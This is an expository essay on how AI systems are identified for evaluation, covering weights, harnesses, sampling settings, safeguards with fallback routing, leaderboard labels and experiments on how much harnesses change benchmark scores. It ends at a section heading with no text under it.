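# What Counts as the Same AI System in Evaluation: Identity, Version Reporting and Fair Comparison

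## What is tested when an AI system is evaluated

AI evaluation tests an AI system to learn what it can do, how reliably it does it and what harm it might cause. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and report a score for a named system. Developers quote these scores when they release a product, and buyers use them to choose between products. Regulators also have an interest in benchmarks, which the European Union's AI Act builds into several of its provisions, as Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

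An evaluation score means little until one knows what the system's name refers to. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that anyone who credits a model with an ability must first settle its identity conditions, the conditions under which two things count as the same thing. They remark that philosophers and machine-learning practitioners rarely discuss this. Vocabulary is part of the problem. Strictly speaking, a model is only the trained network, while an AI system also includes whatever surrounds the model when someone uses or tests it, much of which the user does not see.

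### The parts of a system, from the inside out

The core of the system is a mathematical function. Its architecture is the plan of the calculation, and its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that the calculation uses. Together they fix what the model computes. Harding and Sharadin describe the function as taking a list of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and returning a vector of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, from which the next token will come. The function itself neither takes in nor produces text. More training changes the weights and therefore the scores, so the system may give a different answer to the same question, such as the molar mass of a toxin. A base model is the result of a first large training run, and developers make fine-tuned models by training an existing model further. A checkpoint is the weights as saved at one moment.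 A model has open weights if the developer lets anyone download them. Closed weights stay on the servers of the developer or its partners, and outsiders can only send requests.

A tokenizer cuts the question into tokens before the model receives it. Two tokenizers may cut the toxin's formula in different places, giving the model different input. The effect can be large. Harding and Sharadin cite 2023 work by Mirchandani and colleagues, who found that language models did significantly better on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles when the tokenization was changed.

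Sampling turns the scores back into text. The software first converts the scores into probabilities, usually with a formula that divides each score by a number called the temperature. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would have a 73 per cent chance of coming next at temperature 1, an 88 per cent chance at 0.5 and a 62 per cent chance at 2. The software then draws a token, adds it to the list and repeats the process. Unless it always picks the token with the top score, the same question can get the right molar mass on one run and a wrong one on the next because of the draw alone.

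The system prompt is text that the provider or the evaluator places before the user's message. If it tells the model to answer in one line, the model may get a sum wrong that it would have got right by writing out its working. The wording of the question matters for the same reason. Evaluators now routinely put worked examples before a question or ask for step-by-step reasoning, because both raise scores on many tasks. Trying to bring out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation.

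Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a calculator or a search engine. A calculator gets the arithmetic right, but an answer found with a search engine may come straight from a web page, including any mistakes. Harding and Sharadin point out that a chat window can hide such a call, leading a user to think the model knew a fact that it looked up.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and decides when it stops. The same model can give a wrong answer in a harness that allows one attempt and a correct answer in one that lets it check its sum and try again. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the harness has a huge effect on tests in which a model works through many steps with tools, especially for weaker models.

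Safeguards limit what a released system will do. They include filters and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and refusal training, which changes the model's weights, so they belong to more than one layer of the system. A classifier may stop a question about a toxin, for example. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs such checks on everything the model reads, including search results and files. A harmless question can therefore trigger a filter because of a page that a tool fetched.

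The outermost part is the provider's hardware and serving software. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weights model, each at its own address. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks commercial models, calls each such hosted instance an endpoint in its *Benchmarking Methodology*. A host may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, accept shorter inputs, or have a bug. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison published a chart by Artificial Analysis that compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model from OpenAI, on one mathematics test. Six hosts scored 93.3 per cent, Amazon 83.3, Microsoft's Azure 80.0, and a service called CompactifAI 36.7. CompactifAI's maker advertises highly compressed versions of open models, which may explain the last figure, though the maker also promises that they keep their accuracy. Artificial Analysis has since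 made a regular index of such comparisons. It runs the official weights on its own machines, at the precision the developer recommends, and uses the result as the reference for every host (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A configuration consists of the model, harness, settings and safeguards that an evaluator uses. Settings are choices made at run time, such as temperature, reasoning effort and a token limit. Which parts of a configuration belong to the thing under test, and which are only its circumstances, is partly a matter of choice. Harding and Sharadin include only the weights and architecture. They treat the tokenizer, sampling, prompts and filters as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert judges a vase, and they call this choice largely conventional. Carro and colleagues include a little more. Their identity conditions include the name, the version and whether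 the model is fine-tuned, while settings, tools, budget and hardware belong to what they call the operational context. Theirs is one of several published lists of attributes for evaluators to report. The word "system" also varies in meaning, and in the Artificial Analysis glossary it refers to a dedicated set of computing hardware.

### One leaderboard label, word by word

Leaderboards describe a configuration in a few words. For example, Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one Intelligence Index, lists one entry in its rankings as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)".

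In the name "Claude Opus 5.5", "Claude" is Anthropic's family of models, "Opus" is a class within that family, and "5.5" is the release number. A name like this may refer to a snapshot, which is a version that the provider serves under a fixed and usually dated identifier, or it may be an alias, which the provider can later point to a different snapshot.

"Max" is an effort setting, which governs how many tokens a reasoning model spends. Such a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For the preceding release, Opus 5, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the full name of the setting as "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort". Customers can choose among five levels for Opus 5 (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and Artificial Analysis ranks each level as a separate entry. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), the model used about eight times as many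 tokens at max as at low on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, and the five levels spanned 407 points on the Elo scale, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons.

"With fallback" describes the safeguards, and the label can cover more than one model. When a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5, Anthropic's software can rerun it on a less capable model. Anthropic sends flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or the development of large language models to Opus 5. The classifier blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, with no fallback. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default, but software that calls the models directly gets a refusal unless its developer has turned fallback on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two ways to do that. The developer can accept Anthropic's recommended routing or name up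 to three fallback models in a fixed order. The label "with fallback" does not distinguish between the two.

According to the same developer page, after one flagged request in a multi-step test, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without Opus 5.5 running. Anthropic does not guarantee this, and Opus 5.5 may resume at any time. If a classifier intervenes partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so one answer can contain text from both models. Every response includes the name of the model that produced it, so an evaluator who keeps the records can count how often the fallback model ran.

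Artificial Analysis (2026) did count the rerouted tasks for another Anthropic model, Fable 5, which it tested with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. About 8 per cent of the tasks in its index went to Opus 4.8, whereas Anthropic reports a figure of under 5 per cent of sessions in ordinary use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the share was 9 per cent, and the published score was 53 per cent, more than seven points above Opus 4.8 on its own. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the rerouted questions as on the whole test, it supplied about four of those 53 points, and marking every refusal as wrong would have given a score near 49 for the same weights. Either score would be valid, but the higher one describes a product that contains two models, while the lower one describes Fable 5 with its filters on and no fallback.

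The label omits much of the configuration. Artificial Analysis tested Opus 5 on office work in its own harness, Stirrup, but ran it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, for its coding index. The label also omits the provider and the version of the index. Opus 5 at max effort scored 61 on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, 51 in a later comparison on version 4.3.2, and 44 on the model's own page, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*. These scores are not evidence that the model got worse, because the company has revised the index several times. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists version 5.0.1. A score copied without its version number can therefore mislead even when its label is exact.

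### Two questions of sameness, and two meanings of "same"

When people ask whether "the same system" took two tests, they may be asking about two systems that exist at the same time. Philosophers call this a question of synchronic identity. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same underlying model as its Mythos 5, with additional safeguards for public use. Whether they are one system or two depends on whether the safeguards count as part of the system.

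Or they may mean one system before and after a change, which is a question of diachronic identity. Anthropic says that it keeps adjusting the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 so that they block fewer legitimate requests. An evaluator who tests Opus 5.5 twice, some months apart, may therefore find the same name and weights but different classifiers. A question about toxins that went to a substitute model in the first test may reach Opus 5.5 itself in the second. Someone then has to decide whether the earlier score still applies.

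The word "same" is also ambiguous. It can mean being one and the same thing, as the morning star and the evening star are one planet, or being exactly alike, as two new coins from one mint are. If two laboratories each download gpt-oss-120b, they have two separate files with identical contents, which they can confirm by comparing checksums, short fingerprints computed from the contents. If the first laboratory then fine-tunes its file, that file is still the one it downloaded, but it no longer matches the original, while the second laboratory's file still does. The match is normally what matters to an evaluator, because a score on the original carries over to any exact copy run in the same way but may not carry over to the altered file. Outsiders cannot check for a match when the weights are closed, because they have only the provider's name for the model and its answers.

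A gap between two benchmark scores may come from the models, the harnesses, the settings, the providers or chance, and a reader cannot tell which from the scores alone. On GDPval-AA v2, Opus 5 at max effort led Fable 5 by 114 Elo points, but the gap between Opus 5's own lowest and highest effort settings was more than three times as large, so a reader who did not know the settings could conclude little from the lead. To isolate one cause, an evaluator has to hold the others constant. When Artificial Analysis compares hosts, it fixes temperature and reasoning mode so that any difference reflects the endpoint. Under its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, a difference is statistically significant only when the whole confidence interval (the range of scores compatible with the results once chance is allowed for) lies outside the range of the reference. To make such comparisons, an evaluator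 must first decide which differences are between systems and which are only in how one system ran.

There are four competing views of what counts as the same AI system. The narrowest identifies a system with its weights and architecture, so the tokenizer and everything around it are not part of the system. A wider view includes the whole configuration as run, so changing the harness or the effort setting makes a new system. A third view counts two systems as the same if they behave the same, however they are built. The fourth holds that there is no single answer, because sameness depends on the purpose of the question, including purposes set by law.

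## The view that a model is its weights and architecture

Harding and Sharadin give the fullest statement of the narrowest view. They start with capability claims of the form "M is able to do X", where M is a model and X is a task such as passing a bar exam or writing a phishing email. Such a claim describes a general ability, just as "Jian can hit a home run" does not mean that Jian will hit one on the next pitch. It also describes the model, as distinct from its users. A model that cannot create malware alone might still help inexperienced programmers create it. Harding and Sharadin make two choices to settle what M refers to.

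### Where the model begins and ends

A language model can be described as a mathematical function, a piece of software, or a process running on particular chips. Harding and Sharadin describe it as a function because people usually leave out the rest when they make claims about models. People who say that GPT-4 can pass a bar exam, for example, do not add which processors it ran on. Harding and Sharadin think their account would also cover claims about a model on specific hardware, but they use the simpler description for ease of exposition.

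The other choice is where to draw the model's boundary. Harding and Sharadin include only the function and count everything else, from the tokenizer to the filters, as background conditions. This matches how evaluators speak, since they change these conditions from test to test and still refer to one model. Some evaluators never have the model generate text. In a multiple-choice test, they can compare the scores for the tokens A, B, C and D and take the highest as the answer, without sampling. If sampling were part of the model, it would be hard to say what this procedure tests.

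### Ability as success when the model tries

The boundary matters to Harding and Sharadin's theory of what an ability is. They think most practitioners use a simple definition, on which a model is able to do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. This definition allows for bad prompts, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, but it can also count coincidental successes as abilities. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but only because it was told to output 57. Similarly, a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers can score highly without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

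They therefore add a condition, adapted from an old philosophical idea that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, this holds reliably across a range of questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, the model succeeds at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for producing output that is best explained this way, without assuming that models have intentions. An evaluator can test for trying by altering the question. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. If 24 replaced 23, the model under orders would still output 57, so its answer was not an attempt at addition.

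The evaluator repeats the test under several sets of background conditions and calculates the success rate among only the outputs that were attempts. Suppose a model receives 100 sums with a certain prompt, refuses 60 and gets 38 of the other 40 right. Its benchmark score is 38 per cent, but it succeeds in 95 per cent of its attempts, and success with one such prompt is enough to credit it with the ability. Harding and Sharadin add that the evidence is weaker when the model attempts only a few of the questions.

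This analysis requires the model to stay the same while the prompts vary. An evaluator looking for "some set of background conditions" tries one prompt after another on a single model. If the prompt were part of the model, each new prompt would make a new model. A terse prompt that fails and a step-by-step prompt that succeeds would then test two models, one without the ability and one with it, and elicitation could not reveal an ability that the terse prompt had missed. Harding and Sharadin would also lose the distinction between competence, what a model can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. They use that distinction again to argue that a fair comparison may use different prompts for different models.

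Researchers in machine learning also hold the model constant when they define capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour for which the model's average score, over a distribution of questions and a distribution of prompts, is well above a baseline. The paper distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. If a model gets 95 per cent right with one prompt and 20 per cent with each of four others, its average is 35 per cent. Against a baseline of 50 per cent, the capability would be latent at most, whereas Harding and Sharadin would credit the model with it because of its score with the best prompt. Both conclusions depend on all five prompts having gone to the same model.

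The narrow boundary is also useful for thinking about safeguards. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that stops every harmful output of a certain kind, so the model and filter together cannot produce one. In their view, the model still has the general ability and lacks only the ability to exercise it in that deployment, much as a person is able to break vases even when the only vase in reach is in thick bubble wrap. Anyone who worries that the filter might fail, or that a thief might copy the weights, needs to know about the model's general ability.

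### Features that no tester can change

Harding and Sharadin also propose what they call the fixed-point perspective, under which a feature of the surrounding software belongs to the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations of the model. Prompts and temperature vary from one evaluation to the next, so they are not part of the model.

The rule affects commercial products. Suppose a company offers a model only through a website and begins every conversation with a hidden instruction to answer in one line. Outside testers cannot remove the instruction, so it is present in all their tests, and under the rule it is part of the model. If the model gets long sums wrong because it never writes out its working, the testers have found a real limit of the model and cannot attribute the errors to a bad prompt. But the company can remove the instruction, and once it runs a single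 test that way, the instruction is no longer constant across all evaluations and so is no longer part of the model.

Harding and Sharadin describe the case better when they discuss deployment. For a commercial model behind a web application, they advise an evaluator who cares about the deployed product to hold constant whatever users cannot change and vary only the prompt. The result is a claim about what the model can do in that deployment, with the hidden instruction as a background condition. What the model can do without that instruction remains an open question until someone can test it.

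On the narrow view, removing a safeguard changes which model is being tested only if the safeguard is in the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) recommends giving outside evaluators access to a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not gone through the training that makes harmful outputs less likely. That training changes the weights, so on this view the helpful-only version is a different model, and its scores are only indirect evidence about the released one. If the developer instead switches off a filter or deletes a system prompt, the evaluators are still testing the released model.

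Harding and Sharadin also conclude from their rule that when scaffolding becomes especially complex, as in systems that chain together many calls to a language model, it is appropriate to treat it as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model. This does not obviously follow, because the rule is about constancy and evaluators can swap a complex harness as well as a simple one. It does follow if people give the combination of model and harness its own name and always test the two together.

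Recent experiments add to the case for counting a model with a harness as a new model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes large and robust gains when stronger systems build harnesses for weaker models, whose weights stay the same. Under the conditional analysis, such a harness looks like another background condition, which implies that the weaker model had the ability all along. This is hard to accept if the harness performs much of the task. The requirement that the model be trying rules out a prompt that simply contains the answer, as Harding and Sharadin intend. It does not clearly rule out a harness that performs half of a calculation, because the final answer would still change when the numbers in the problem change and stay the same when the problem is reworded.

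The kind of help a harness gives is therefore a better guide to whether it makes a new model than how complex the harness is. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes three cases: an outside resource may supply a finished result, preserve something the model produced, or carry out part of the inference. A file in which a model stores its own notes preserves its work. If the model fails without the file, it may still have the ability and lack only the conditions for using it. A program that generates candidate answers and checks each one carries out part of the inference, so crediting the success to the weights alone is misleading.

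Training can move such work from the harness into the weights. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) treats a model and its harness as a joint teacher, whose behaviour a second model of the same size learns to reproduce. In its experiments on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, a model trained to write out longer reasoning matched and eventually exceeded the accuracy of a model that used shorter reasoning and a search program. On the narrow view, adding the search program does not change the model but the extra training makes a new one, although a user might notice no difference between the resulting systems.

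### Different weights, the same function

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, "in other words, by the function they compute". The two descriptions are not equivalent, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

A very small network can show this. It has one input, one output and two hidden units, which do the intermediate calculations. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's output is the sum of the two units' results. The table lists each unit's input weight, constant and output weight, in that order.

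| Version | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output for an input of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| Units swapped | 1, 1, 3 | 2, −1, 1 | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 4, −2, 0.5 | 1, 1, 3 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| Output weight of unit 1 nudged | 2, −1, 1.001 | 1, 1, 3 | 5.005 + 12 = 17.005 |

Swapping the units changes the number in all six positions but leaves the output the same for every input, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. Rescaling also leaves the output the same, because the change to the output weight cancels the change to the other two numbers. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a change that alters the weights but not the function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general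 proof for reordering the units in a hidden layer of any width.

The number of equivalent versions grows very quickly. A layer of 10 hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a network with two such layers has about 13 trillion. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which traces the result to work from 1990 and 1993, a simple layered network has at least as many equivalent versions as the product of these counts over all its hidden layers. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists sparse networks and linear residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, among the designs that break this symmetry. Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, have residual connections, but these bypass a whole feed-forward block, so the hidden units inside the block can still change places.

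The best reply is to identify a model by the function it computes and to treat the weights as one way of representing that function. On this view, a laboratory that shuffled the hidden units of gpt-oss-120b would still have the same model, because the function would be unchanged apart from tiny rounding differences, even though the file's checksum would change. Matching checksums would still prove that two copies are the same model, but copies with different checksums could also be the same model.

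This reply has two drawbacks. First, it makes sameness harder to establish from the files. An engineer could undo the known kinds of reordering and rescaling before comparing two sets of weights, but other changes might also leave the function the same. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies networks that, like the one in the example, replace negative values with zero. It notes that it is unknown when reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, and its results suggest that others become more likely as networks get deeper and less likely as the layers and the input get wider together. Second, two networks with different architectures would be one model if they computed the same function. That brings the view close to one based on behaviour, although it requires agreement on every possible input, which no test can cover.

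### One more training step

The narrow view also has the difficulty that even a very small change to the weights can create a new model. The last row of the table shows what a single step of further training might do. One weight moves from 1 to 1.001 and the output moves from 17 to 17.005, so the function has changed. Harding and Sharadin accept that such a change makes a new model. They write that fine-tuning leaves two models, one from before the tuning and one from after. They see only a difference of degree between tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. Their approach, which they describe as synchronic, has no place for a single model that persists through training.

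Taken strictly, this view implies that many published scores are for models that nobody uses. If a developer tests a checkpoint, trains it for one more step and releases the result, the published scores are for a model it did not release. A host that rounds the weights to save memory also creates a new model, even if it sells that model under the old name.

The reply is that a score can carry over from one model to another if an evaluator has reason to think the two have the same abilities, as distinct models may. Harding and Sharadin give such reasons for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model using people's preferences between answers. This tuning involves few updates compared with the earlier training, the usual algorithms penalise large shifts in the model's outputs, a little further tuning undoes it, and suitable prompts get round it. They conclude that, for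 most abilities, it changes how often a model attempts a task but not how well it does when it makes the attempt.

They also discuss a hypothetical case where this reasoning fails. If tuning worked so well that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech, it would be natural to say that the ability was gone, yet "if the model tried, it would succeed" might still be true. For such cases, they suggest an amendment under which an ability requires a practically available action, meaning one that the model has a reasonable probability of producing. A modest amount of tuning might leave every ability in place or make one practically unavailable, so an evaluator has to test the tuned model rather than judge the change by its size.

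Testing a fine-tuned model can also provide evidence about the original. If a small amount of fine-tuning is enough to make a model succeed at a task, Harding and Sharadin take this as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the computing power the tuning needed. Using one model as evidence about the other makes sense only if the two are distinct and closely related, as the narrow view describes them.

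*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, takes a similar approach to small changes. It requires developers to identify which tested versions were identical to the deployed model, or to make clear that none was. If none was, the report must estimate how far the capability of at least one tested version differs from that of the deployed model. The estimate may be qualitative, so a developer could comply with a sentence of informed judgement. Still, the rule rightly requires developers to say how different two models are before using one's score for the other.

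### A boundary that depends on other people's tests

The fixed-point rule has the odd implication that whether a feature is part of a model depends on what other evaluators have done. Developers train a language model with one tokenizer, and almost every evaluator keeps it. Harding and Sharadin defend leaving the tokenizer outside the model by pointing to tokenization experiments like those of Mirchandani and colleagues. If nobody had run such experiments, the rule would place the tokenizer inside the model, even though the network would be the same. The rule is also circular, because one must already know which tests evaluate this model before asking what they have in common.

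Testers of hosted systems may not even know what stayed constant. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that providers change system prompts, filters, settings and weights without announcing it or changing the public name. Two testers may therefore believe they used the same hidden prompt when the provider had replaced it between their tests. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems for businesses, concludes that a closed model has no score of its own, because no evaluator can control all of the provider's route, the numerical precision and the limits on inputs and outputs. It therefore does not rank models alone. A claim can still be about a set of weights even if testers only ever access those weights through a service, so this argument does not refute the narrow view. But for closed models, all the outside evidence for such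 a claim is indirect.

One could repair the rule by placing outside the model anything evaluators could vary, whether or not they have done so. The tokenizer would then be outside, and so would the hidden prompt, because the developer can delete it. Little would be left inside except the weights and architecture, which is where Harding and Sharadin originally drew the line. But the repair would also remove their reason for saying that elaborate scaffolding creates a new model, since someone could always run the same weights in another harness.

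Their own position is more modest. They treat the boundary as mostly a convention, and the right convention as the one that best serves the aims of model evaluation. A convention can reasonably depend on what people do, so the odd implication is less of a problem for it than for a claim about what models are in themselves. But this also means that the weights have no privileged status, and the narrow boundary has to be justified for each kind of evaluation. It is justified when the question is what someone could do with a stolen or downloaded copy of the weights, because that person can discard every filter, prompt and harness that came with them. It is much less useful to a customer choosing between two finished products, who gets all of those parts together.

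## The view that the system is the model together with its harness and settings

The configuration view treats the whole product as the system, as a customer would. Under this view, two tests concern the same AI system only if they used the same weights, harness and settings.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this view in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They discuss agents, which are language models that use tools to work through long tasks in many steps. They write an agent's benchmark score as B(M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness, so the score is undefined until both are specified. "Opus 4.5 scores 45.9 per cent" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the harness.

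This does not yet show that the pair is the system. Zhang and colleagues accept that a deployed agent combines a model and a harness, but they add that anyone comparing models must still isolate the model's contribution. That is possible if, for example, model A beats model B by five points in every harness. Each score is still a joint product of model and harness, but A's lead does not depend on the harness. If A instead leads by ten points in one harness and trails by fourteen in another, nobody can say which model is better without naming a harness, and it makes more sense to treat the pair as the unit.

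### How the harness gets into the score

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent as a loop. The harness keeps a record of everything that has happened so far. At each step it builds a text from that record and sends it to the model. The model outputs an action, such as a command, and the harness runs the command, filters the output and adds it to the record. The loop ends when the model submits its work or the harness reaches a limit. The model therefore receives only what the harness includes in the text, including any information about earlier steps.

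Suppose a model is repairing a bug and runs a test suite that prints 4,000 lines, with the one useful error message near the top. If the harness keeps only the last 200 lines, the message never reaches the model, which uses its remaining steps on guesses. If the harness searches the output for failures, the same model may fix the bug at the next step. The stopping rule also affects the result, since a repair that needs 55 steps counts as a failure under a 50-step limit.

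Zhang and colleagues borrow terms from control engineering, calling the harness the controller and assigning it three properties. A run is stable if its expected distance from the goal never grows from one step to the next. Context drift measures how far the content of the model's input has moved from the original task. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction. If the harness detects a failed command at step 12 but the model receives the correction at step 15, the lag is three steps, during which the model acts on incorrect information.

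They conclude that a better model can make faults rarer but cannot improve the response to a fault once it occurs. This goes too far, because a capable model can check whether an edit took effect, rerun a failed command or save notes in a file, and these behaviors come from its weights. They recommend that future evaluations measure drift and lag, but did not measure either in their own experiment. The loop explains why a harness can change a score, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the change.

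### Dividing the credit between model and harness

Zhang and colleagues split the variance of the scores into parts due to the model, the harness and the interaction between them. A made-up grid of two models and two harnesses shows how this works.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Average | 55 | 47 | 51 |

The four scores lie 9, 11, 1 and 3 points from their overall average of 51, and the average of the squares of these distances is 53, which is the total variance. The two model averages, 50 and 52, each lie one point from 51, so the model accounts for 1 of the 53. The harness averages, 55 and 47, each lie four points from 51, so the harness accounts for 16. The remaining 36 is the interaction, which measures how badly the row and column averages predict the individual scores. Model A is one point below average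 and harness 1 is four points above, so the averages predict 54 for the two together, but the score is 60. Each of the four predictions misses by six points, and six squared is 36.

Most of the variance here comes from how the models and harnesses combine. Model B trails by ten points with one harness and leads by fourteen with the other, so its average lead of two points describes neither case.

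Zhang and colleagues use the same labels for a different pair of numbers from their experiment. For each model, they take the variance of its scores across harnesses, then average over the models. In the grid, model A's scores have a variance of 100 and model B's a variance of 4, so the average harness variance is 52. Doing the same for models within each harness gives 25 and 49, for an average model variance of 37. These averages add up to 89, but the total variance is only 53. The sum counts the interaction twice, because 52 is the harness part plus the interaction (16 + 36) and 37 is the model part plus the interaction (1 + 36).

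The double counting affects their test of their own thesis. In terms of the three-way split, the thesis is that the harness part and the interaction together are larger than the model part. They say an experiment would refute this if the average model variance were larger than the average harness variance. But both averages include the interaction, so it cancels, and the test only compares the model part with the harness part. The test can therefore reject the thesis when it is true. Suppose the rows of the grid were harnesses and the columns were models, so that the model part was 16, the harness part 1 and the interaction still 36. The average model variance would be 52 and the average harness variance 37, so the test would reject the thesis. Yet the harness part and the interaction would add up to 37, which is more than the model part of 16, as the thesis claims.

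Any grid that passes the test also satisfies the thesis, but some grids that satisfy the thesis fail the test. A more serious problem is that the thesis credits the interaction to the harness, when it belongs equally to the model. In the original grid, the model part and the interaction also add up to 37, which is more than the harness part of 16, so one could defend the opposite thesis with the same data. For the question of identity, the size of the interaction matters more than whether the model or the harness has the larger effect.

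### Experiments that found large harness effects

Zhang and colleagues first cite results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering in real code repositories, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. The six leading models in SEAL scored between 41.0 and 45.9 per cent, so switching harness changed one model's score by about twice the gap between the first and sixth models. This comparison exaggerates the harness's importance relative to the model's, though, because models at the top of a leaderboard are bound to have similar scores.

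The gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, are much larger. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to Python projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in SWE-agent and 34 per cent in the leaderboard's own Generalist harness. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46 and 12 per cent respectively, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the Generalist harness. However, SWE-agent is built for working in code repositories, so these gaps partly reflect the difference between a specialised harness and a general one.

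Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a similar example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. They list nine harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6, with scores from 58.0 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code to 79.8 per cent in ForgeCode. Different organisations built the harnesses, and some may have put much more work into this benchmark than others.

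Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they gave three models the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination of model and harness and a limit of 50 steps. The minimal harness passed on the whole history and raw error messages, and never retried a failed tool. The improved harness summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried after temporary failures. The full harness also checked the model's work at every step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier checkpoint. The average scores, in per cent, were as follows.

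| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The paper reports that the average harness variance was 7.8 times the average model variance (18.48 against 2.37). Both figures include the interaction between model and harness, which is 1.81. Counting the interaction separately leaves 16.67 for the harness and 0.56 for the model, out of a total of 19.04. The harness part is then about 30 times the model part, so the reported ratio understates the result.

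The same split weakens their claim about rankings, because rankings can change between harnesses only through the interaction, which makes up only 9 per cent of the variance. They count six reversals in nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, or one extra success in 200 attempts, and those pairs of models were tied in the first of the two runs. The experiment is good evidence that a better harness raises scores, but it provides little evidence about whether the best model depends on the harness.

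*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested more combinations, running seven harnesses with ten models once on each of 274 office, software and business tasks. It gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. No harness was best for every model. On a further 26 tasks with images and other media, Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw.

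The gaps were wider for complete success than for partial credit. With GLM-5.3, the share of tasks that earned full credit was 13.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex, although the average scores were less than two points apart. Yao and colleagues also tested what a user would gain by choosing a separate harness for each model, making the choice on some tasks and checking it on others. Compared with one shared harness, separate choices raised the full-credit rate by about 2.6 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14. A user who cares about average quality could therefore pick one good harness for all models.

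The choice of harness also affected scores in *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027), almost as much as the choice of model did. The study ran ten models in five harnesses on 420 tasks from a simulated company, with two ways of presenting the tools. An agent passed a task only if a judge model accepted the outcome and the company's database ended up in the right state. With the model and the tool presentation held constant, the gap between the best and worst harness had a median of 8.6 points and ranged from 3.5 to 15.4. The models' median scores ranged from 61.9 to 72.5 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points.

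### Experiments that found small ones

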